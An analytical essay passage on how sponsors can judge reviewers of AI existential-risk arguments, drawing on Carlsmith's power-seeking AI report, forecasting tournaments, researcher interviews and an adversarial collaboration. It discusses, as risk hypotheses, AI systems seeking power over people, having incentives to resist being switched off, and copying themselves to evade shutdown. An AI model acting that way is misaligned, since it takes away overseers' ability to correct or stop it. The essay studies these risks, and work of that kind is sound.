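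The schedule also gave the researchers only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, whereas Dewey spent 100 hours on one agenda. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time or a better-matched reviewer might have prevented many of these. But another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and ease.

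They recommend that future studies keep researchers closer to their own specialities. This should reduce objections from people who don't know the earlier work, but two specialists can still expect different results from an untried technique.

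## Forecasting record as a criterion for reviewers

A forecasting record, unlike the scores in the *TASTE* study, compares someone's judgement with what happened. Goldman thought track record might be the best evidence available to outsiders. Forecasting tournaments provide it in a convenient form, because everyone answers the same questions in advance and anyone can look up the scores later without knowing the subject.

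Such a record is also hard to fake. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Over many questions, a lucky guesser will score worse than a skilled forecaster.

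However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, while a reviewer of AI risk research may have to judge claims about 2070 or 2100. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good case for studying this problem because subject specialists and superforecasters answered nearly the same questionnaire about it.

### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

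Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

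1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
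6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith did not treat this figure as precise. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mainly people who worried about it.

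Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked outsiders for reviews, and he published twelve of them with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. The reviewers included the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, Soares of MIRI, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, and Eli Lifland, who forecasts with the group Samotsvety. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Soares and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, had already commented on earlier stages of the project.

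An academic economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the shared format. Because Carlsmith disclosed this, readers can work out how much the missing review could change the median. The median of the twelve published totals is 2.75%. Adding the economist's total, whatever it was, would put the median between 2% and 3.5%.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, recruited 21 more reviewers, some of whom were also AI experts. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final revisions in May 2023.

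### What the separate premises revealed

The specialists' totals ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), though six of the twelve lay between 0.5% and 12%. A donor would learn more from the specialists' answers to each premise than from the totals alone, which show little except that the specialists disagreed.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Software engineer | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
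|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | no answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
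| Overall | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070. If someone did, his figures imply a 17% chance that humanity would permanently lose power, about twice Carlsmith's 8%. The engineer thought the systems were very likely but expected people to notice early failures and correct them. By late 2026, Wallace's 10% for the first premise looks far too low. Changing it to 90% and keeping his other answers raises his total to about 15%, while the engineer's stays at 2%.

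The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three premises would all hold, compared with his 21%. If those held, they gave a 0.5% chance that the last three would too, compared with his 25%. They expected people to build dangerous systems but not to lose permanent control of the world to them.

The format did not remove every misunderstanding. According to Carlsmith's table, the computer scientist may have meant either more than 99% or more than 0.99% for the first premise, and may have misread the last one. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because the phrase "strategic awareness" could mean two things.

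In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) explains why the superforecasters' forecasts changed his views only a little. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust numbers alone on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics.

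He accepted that, by the rule of conservation of expected evidence, he had to be somewhat less worried after seeing their lower figures. He had not written down a prediction, but he thought he would have expected lower figures, which makes the required change smaller.

Carlsmith judged the reviews as an insider, by their reasoning. But he also suspected that good forecasters' main advantage may be in deciding how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to convey in writing. If so, an insider who judges reviews only by their written arguments will ignore the skill the sponsor hired the superforecasters for.

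By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to above 10%. One of Soares's objections may have contributed. Soares thought few AI systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising the fifth premise for this kind of reason. Raising the probability of that premise alone from 40% to 80% would double the overall estimate.

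### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, blamed part of the gap between 5% and 77% on the method of multiplying the premises' probabilities. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%, which pushes the total for n premises towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures.

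Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct if each is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, but this is hard to do. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that three things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if they are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But if the first goes wrong, governments and companies are probably incompetent, so the second has an 82% chance of going wrong. If the second goes wrong too, the third has an 89% chance. The chance that all three go wrong is therefore about 36%, nearly three times the 12.5% from multiplying the separate estimates.

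Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. In an appendix, he reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still reaches about 5%. He also restates both the full and shortened arguments in terms of survival. Soares replied that restating them this way does not help, because humanity then survives if any one of the premises holds, so moderate probabilities push the answer towards survival.

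Soares suggested trying an argument in which humanity survives only if several conditions all hold. It might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (Soares said that these were not his own numbers) would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. The chance of catastrophe would then be 77.5%, even though none of the three estimates looks extreme.

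Carlsmith answered that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In his view, an author has to find out how many steps an argument has. The AI risk argument has at least three, because AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail. Reasonable people can doubt each separately. He also thought humanity might survive without meeting all of Soares's conditions, for example if AI arrived sooner but proved easy to control. He agreed that general incompetence could link several premises and wanted to think more about such links.

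Lifland had a related complaint about the report's focus on avoiding catastrophe. He wanted reviewers to think about which situations would make a good outcome likely, as players of a strategy board game often think about which positions would make them likely to win. Otherwise, reviewers may consider whether one group of systems will take over and forget that every developer must avoid releasing such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 20% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would do so is 89%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state in which nobody releases such systems is important, but he thought forecasting a good outcome in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

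The reviews offer some support for Soares. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. This evidence is imperfect, because a direct estimate may include catastrophes that the premises leave out, and multiplying a group's medians may not give the median of its members' totals. The bias can't explain Thorstad's total either, since someone trying to look moderate would not give figures of 0.1% and 0.5%.

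A sponsor can keep the benefit of separate premises by also asking reviewers to give a direct estimate and explain any large difference between it and the estimate their premises imply. Good Judgment's survey included a question of this kind, which the earlier reviewers had not been asked.

### The 2022 tournament

The specialists and superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought both kinds of participant together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, they were testing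 whether skill at predicting other participants' answers could serve as an early sign of reliability.

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

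The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce an agreed estimate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

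A simpler explanation may be that the four months included only a few hours of real discussion. One participant said that their subgroup had barely argued and that forecasters had put in much less effort than readers assumed. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and had forgotten the subject by the time replies came. Their teammates were about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. The institute later tried a smaller adversarial collaboration between sceptical and worried forecasters.

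Some of the difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may also reflect who joined and who stayed, rather than expertise. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's results, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

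Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it used percentages. At the time, nobody had tested whether the wording affected the tournament's participants as much. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

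### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Some concerned AI, including three about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares each group's probabilities with what happened.

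| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are far from independent. The evidence is closer to that of a single question, on which the experts did two to four times better. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

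The results on climate technology also make the experts' success on AI less impressive. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Perhaps specialists generally expect their own technologies to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

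Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. A sponsor who wants good forecasts may therefore gain more from hiring several forecasters than from finding the best one.

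The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' short-term accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. On this evidence, an outsider could not have used the accuracy scores to choose between participants who were worried about long-term risk and those who were not.

More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed predictions from the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

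Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters but still underestimated its progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

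Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some of his own were informal remarks, so this is weaker evidence than a tournament. But he reports his own misses, and his finding about superforecasters agrees with the institute's.

### What a good record can vouch for

Even if the superforecasters underestimated AI, that would explain little of why they gave Carlsmith's argument only 1%. They gave the first premise 80%, and raising it to 100% while leaving the others unchanged would increase their total only to 1.25%. They disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether people would correct dangerous systems in time, and none of the questions resolved so far tests that.

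The speed of progress does affect the later premises indirectly. Carlsmith pointed out that faster progress leaves less time to learn from failures, and Soares thought humanity's chances would be much better if human-level AI arrived after 2070. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress therefore have a reason to reconsider their estimates of 25% for the fourth premise and 5% for the fifth. How much they should change these estimates depends on how much they relied on having plenty of time.

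Forecasting AI's abilities may also take different skills from forecasting its effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks why the economy and daily life have changed so little. Todd observes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The superforecasters' worst errors were about test scores, so those errors may be weak evidence against their doubts about Carlsmith's later premises, which concern AI's effects on the world. But the small economic effect so far doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe, since a system could become dangerous before it has much effect on GDP.

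Forecasting records on rare events build up very slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many separate disasters a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance, as the two groups did for extinction by AI. Each disaster that fails to happen favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. The record would favour the second forecaster by ten to one only after 87 such questions with no disaster. A single disaster would favour the first by about eight to one, but a forecast of human extinction could not be scored if the extinction happened.

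People with good records also disagree about AI. Lifland's estimate for Carlsmith's argument was 30%, thirty times the superforecasters' median. A commenter on the tournament observed that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, which both did especially well in another forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and disclosed also holding the higher estimates. Still, a sponsor who asks for "good forecasters" could get very different verdicts depending on where the forecasters come from.

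A forecasting record is therefore most useful when the claims under review resemble the questions on which the reviewer earned it. A superforecaster is well suited to reviewing a prediction about next year's test scores or company revenues, though the recent results suggest pairing them with someone who knows the technology. For a claim about 2070, their record is some evidence that they handle probabilities carefully, and an outsider should treat their estimate as one informed opinion.

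The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91).

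## Whether a reviewer will change their mind on good evidence

MIRI asked in 2013 for reviewers who had shown they could change their minds. A good forecasting record is not enough to show this ability, because a forecaster can score well for years without facing a good argument against their whole view of a subject.

A reviewer is responsive to evidence if sound arguments move them more often than unsound ones do. "Move" must be defined in advance, such as making the reviewer at least double or halve the odds they give to some claim. Their responsiveness is s − u, where s is the probability that a sound argument moves them and u is the probability that an unsound one does. The last two columns of the table show how confident a sponsor who started at 50% should be that an argument is sound after seeing the reviewer's reaction.

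| Reviewer | s | u | s − u | If the argument moves them | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Stubborn | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Discriminating | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 86% | 31% |

Given 50 sound arguments and 50 unsound ones, the credulous reviewer would change their mind 80 times, the discriminating reviewer 35 times and the stubborn reviewer 5 times. A sponsor who chose whoever changed their mind most often would hire the credulous reviewer, whose reactions don't indicate whether an argument is sound.

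The likelihood ratio s/u measures how strongly a single change of mind indicates that an argument is sound, but it can make a reviewer who hardly ever changes their mind look more useful than they are. A reviewer persuaded by 2% of sound arguments and 0.1% of unsound ones has a ratio of 20, yet in nearly every review they would not change their mind, and the sponsor would learn almost nothing.

A reviewer may respond well to arguments that AI is dangerous and ignore all arguments that it isn't, or the reverse, so each direction needs its own s and u. A reviewer also should not change their view again because of an argument they have already taken into account, however good it is.

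Researchers can measure whether people change their minds on good evidence when the right answers are known. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI systems argue about them. The study counted wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong. Among people who began strongly confident in a wrong answer, a single AI adviser corrected 41.9% and a debate between two AIs corrected 33.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers can't use this method on the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer.

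### The reviewers MIRI wanted

In the 2013 discussion of a sponsor who wanted an independent review, a MIRI representative, apparently Muehlhauser again, said the main difficulty was getting "top-quality, relatively rational people" to spend hundreds of hours learning the material and working through the arguments. The representative said four people would be welcome on those terms: the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Peter Norvig, Norvig's co-author Stuart Russell, and the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen. Andrew Ng, who was training large neural networks at Google, was a harder case because MIRI did not know how to get 400 hours of his time.

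All five have since written or spoken about AI risk. Aaronson probably came closest to spending the hours on it, though not with MIRI. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson divided people worried about AI into an Orthodox branch, typified by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a Reform branch that included himself. Reform members accept that AI might endanger civilisation. But they worry at least as much about people misusing AI as about AI deceiving its makers, and they expect a slow disaster that well-informed people can see coming decades ahead.

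The following March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. One reason was that he rejected, for practical purposes, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He thought education had improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. His emotional answer, as he called it, was that fearing something for its intelligence reminded him of the bullies at his school.

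Aaronson has kept listening to the other side. In a comment under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he argued that Yudkowsky could be wildly overconfident and still deserve credit for seeing decades early how much alignment matters. In February, Aaronson (2026) announced that he was hosting Soares at the University of Texas to discuss Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave no opinion of the book in the announcement. Aaronson thus accepted that the problem was important but rejected MIRI's conclusion about how it would end. A discriminating reviewer might well accept one claim and reject the other, but so might a reviewer who accepted the wrong one.

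Norvig changed his mind about timing. He had told MIRI that AI was hundreds of years away, but in a 2023 *Noema* essay written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, he argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. We can infer little from this about whether he thinks it is dangerous.

Russell became one of the best-known advocates of work on the problem. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. Nielsen published long notes on existential risk in 2023. In a 2025 essay, he argued that alignment would not be enough, because a system that faithfully helped its users could also help them discover catastrophic weapons.

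Ng had begun to change his mind about timelines by the time MIRI mentioned him. In November 2012 he struck the representative as almost certain that human-level AI was a century or more away. By May 2013, after a few months of experiments on Google's server clusters, he was talking about decades. The representative suspected that Ng might have been sounding optimistic for Google's sake. Ng remained unconvinced of the danger. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2023 he said he could not see how AI would lead to human extinction.

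These histories are only weak evidence for MIRI's criterion. Most of the people MIRI called rational came to take the subject seriously, but MIRI picked the names by hand, and at least one of them needed little persuading. The edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook that was current in 2013 already discussed Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly.

AI also changed enormously over the decade. Aaronson wrote that events had already proved many naysayers wrong. A person who updated after machines started writing essays was responding to evidence that even a fairly stubborn reviewer would find hard to ignore. Ng changed his view on timing because of his own experiments, without any of the 400 hours.

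The list also has no comparison group. MIRI did not list equally eminent researchers whom it considered closed-minded, so nobody can check whether those researchers changed their minds less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not on the list, but in 2023 both signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If researchers on and off the list were equally likely to become worried, being on it had a likelihood ratio of 1.

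### When openness comes to mean agreement

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty optimistic" if someone could pay Norvig to spend a lot of time on these issues. He may have meant that Norvig would review the case well, or that Norvig would come to agree with it. A group that is sure it is right can easily confuse the two, because it expects every capable and fair reader to agree eventually. If a reader still disagrees, the group will think them less capable or less fair than it first did. "Open to updating" then means "likely to agree", and the sponsor learns nothing from the reviewer's agreement.

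The sponsor can test for this by asking the authors to name people they consider open-minded but expect to reject the work. Authors who can't name anyone probably use "open-minded" to mean "agrees with us". MIRI would have done reasonably well on a version of this test. The representative said in 2013 that MIRI would trust Shulman, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt to add names to the list with little checking. Christiano had already persuaded MIRI to abandon one position, and he and Steinhardt later advised Open Philanthropy in its largely unfavourable review.

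Asking for hundreds of hours makes the problem worse, since sympathisers are more likely to finish. The representative's example of someone who had done a surprising amount of the reading was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was already giving MIRI money. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* has the same problem. Everyone interviewed was concerned about AI risk and worked at least part of the time on reducing it. AI Impacts told readers plainly that this made the interviewees experts on the evidence but also gave them an incentive to overestimate its strength.

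A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how easily one could mistake a change of opinion for responsiveness to good evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both surveys.

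| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers may have been responding to good arguments that the experts already knew, or any fluent speaker might have persuaded them. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, but this compares the hypothesis that the event tended to raise estimates with the hypothesis that it didn't. It doesn't measure whether the arguments justified the increase. To test that, the organisers would have needed an equally fluent speaker to present a bad argument to a second audience. The downward movement among the experts came from two people.

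### What moved the researchers Gates interviewed

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed a less committed group of 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

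The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that normal development or testing would catch the problem, that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal, or that humans are misaligned with one another too. Those who rejected the second most often said that designers would avoid creating the incentive or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

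Researchers' beliefs about the arrival of human-level AI affected their views of the danger. Those who accepted either argument usually expected human-level AI at some point, but those who expected it were only somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. Of 30 researchers who said it would never happen, 9 also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Gates had the impression that people who had not thought about dates before were the most willing to revise their estimates, much like the newcomers at Harvard.

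Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates also asked 58 of them whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. If the 39 who weren't asked would all have said no, the figure would be 25%.

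These rates are high for a single conversation with a stranger, but they only measure how often people's views moved. Gates presented no deliberately weak argument for comparison, so we can't use the rates to distinguish discriminating reviewers from credulous ones, who might also have reported a lasting effect.

Presentation also mattered in a pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns, in which 28 machine learning researchers read several introductions to AI safety and preferred the technical ones written for people like themselves to the more philosophical ones. A sponsor should therefore be careful about calling a reviewer stubborn because one document failed to persuade them, since the same argument may be more persuasive when rewritten in the language of their own field. If it is, the reviewer was partly responding to style, and a familiar style would presumably make an unsound argument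 more persuasive too.

A sponsor would benefit from knowing in advance whose mind a conversation will change. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for clues such as demographic information, but called the process messy and gave up on publishing the details of the analysis. A sponsor can't rely on this work to pick responsive reviewers.

### An adversarial collaboration

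In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. The institute published the full account in 2024.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in that tournament and explained their forecasts well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff. The institute paid everyone by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, so sceptics will do long reviews if someone pays them. Every two weeks, each participant had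 a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political reaction to recent AI as their reason. Only one mentioned learning about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which sounds like an argument from the other side.

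Misunderstanding does not easily explain this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, and the answers closely matched the arguments the other side had given. The sceptics knew, for example, that their opponents thought that alignment was technically hard and that competition would make companies careless.

These participants were not unusually rigid. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and could at least run an experiment together. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% called it complicated, often because each theory had turned out to hold in some conditions.

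The participants proposed about 250 events that might change their minds by 2030 and made forecasts about the most promising ones. The table gives each group's median answers for five of these events. The groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance it happens | Worried: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
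| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Theorists find a solution to alignment that most careful experts accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

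A finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would move the sceptics from 0.1% to 1%. That is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies their odds by about ten. They also could not expect such a jump often, because by conservation of expected evidence, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. A sponsor comparing reviewers with very different starting points should measure changes in odds.

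The two groups respond to different kinds of evidence. An accepted theoretical solution would nearly eliminate the worried group's concern but would not change the sceptics' views. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This may protect them from many bad arguments, but we would learn little from their reviews of a purely theoretical paper, because s and u would both be close to zero. They could still be excellent reviewers of an experiment.

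For each side, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would see people they trust changing their minds as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible for one person, but if every reviewer on a panel waits for the others to change their minds first, good evidence could take a long time to persuade any of them.

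None of this shows which group responded better to good arguments over the 80 hours, because that depends on whether the case for high risk is sound. The institute also chose participants for how strongly they disagreed, so people who change their minds easily were less likely to be included. Answering even the best question the two sides could find was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

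### Commitments, planted flaws and prizes

Reviewers, like authors, can say beforehand what would change their minds. One participant in *Let’s conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI’s implementation*, a 2016 discussion among effective altruists, warned that without such a statement both MIRI's supporters and its critics would treat the survey's results as confirming what they already believed.

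In MIRI's reply, which Soares apparently wrote, he said he would lose confidence in MIRI's approach, and eventually change course dramatically, without concrete progress in the next four years towards "naturalized AIXI", a mathematical model of an ideal AI that is part of the world it reasons about. He would become more confident if MIRI found pieces of the solution that informed critics had said it would not find. The reply listed five kinds of algorithm that would count as progress, which is more than most authors or reviewers offer, but it did not name anyone outside MIRI to decide whether the progress was good enough.

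Quick commitments can be unreliable. In the adversarial collaboration, participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in incidents of growing size, and the worried group's median answer was that this would raise the risk to 37%. They spent about an hour on a second version, and their median answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Differences in wording may explain part of this, and some participants may also have reasoned that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Either way, a sponsor should ask for reasons as well as a number, and allow time for both.

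A commitment can expose a reviewer who stubbornly holds their position when the agreed evidence arrives, but not one who is credulous. To test for credulity, the sponsor can include a deliberately flawed argument without telling the reviewer. Fiona Godlee and colleagues tried this in a 1998 experiment at the *British Medical Journal*. They added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers, who noticed two on average.

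The sponsor needs an argument known to be sound as well as a flawed one, because a stubborn reviewer will reject the flawed one along with everything else. With the figures from the start of this section, the three reviewers would respond as follows.

| Reviewer | Moved by the sound argument | Unmoved by the flawed one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Stubborn | 5% | 95% | 5% |
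| Discriminating | 60% | 90% | 54% |

If the sponsor initially thought the three types were equally likely, a reviewer who passed both tests would have a 72% chance of being the discriminating type. Passing a second, independent pair of tests would raise this to 91%.

Writing the arguments is the hard part. A mistake in arithmetic tests only whether reviewers check arithmetic, while most disputes about AI risk depend on premises that nobody can yet prove or refute. A suitable flaw might be a premise that covertly assumes the conclusion, or a calculation that multiplies the probabilities of linked events as if they were independent. The sponsor should plant one flaw in an argument for danger and another in an argument for safety, to catch reviewers who check only one side carefully. The sponsor should also tell reviewers that some of the material may be planted, but not which.

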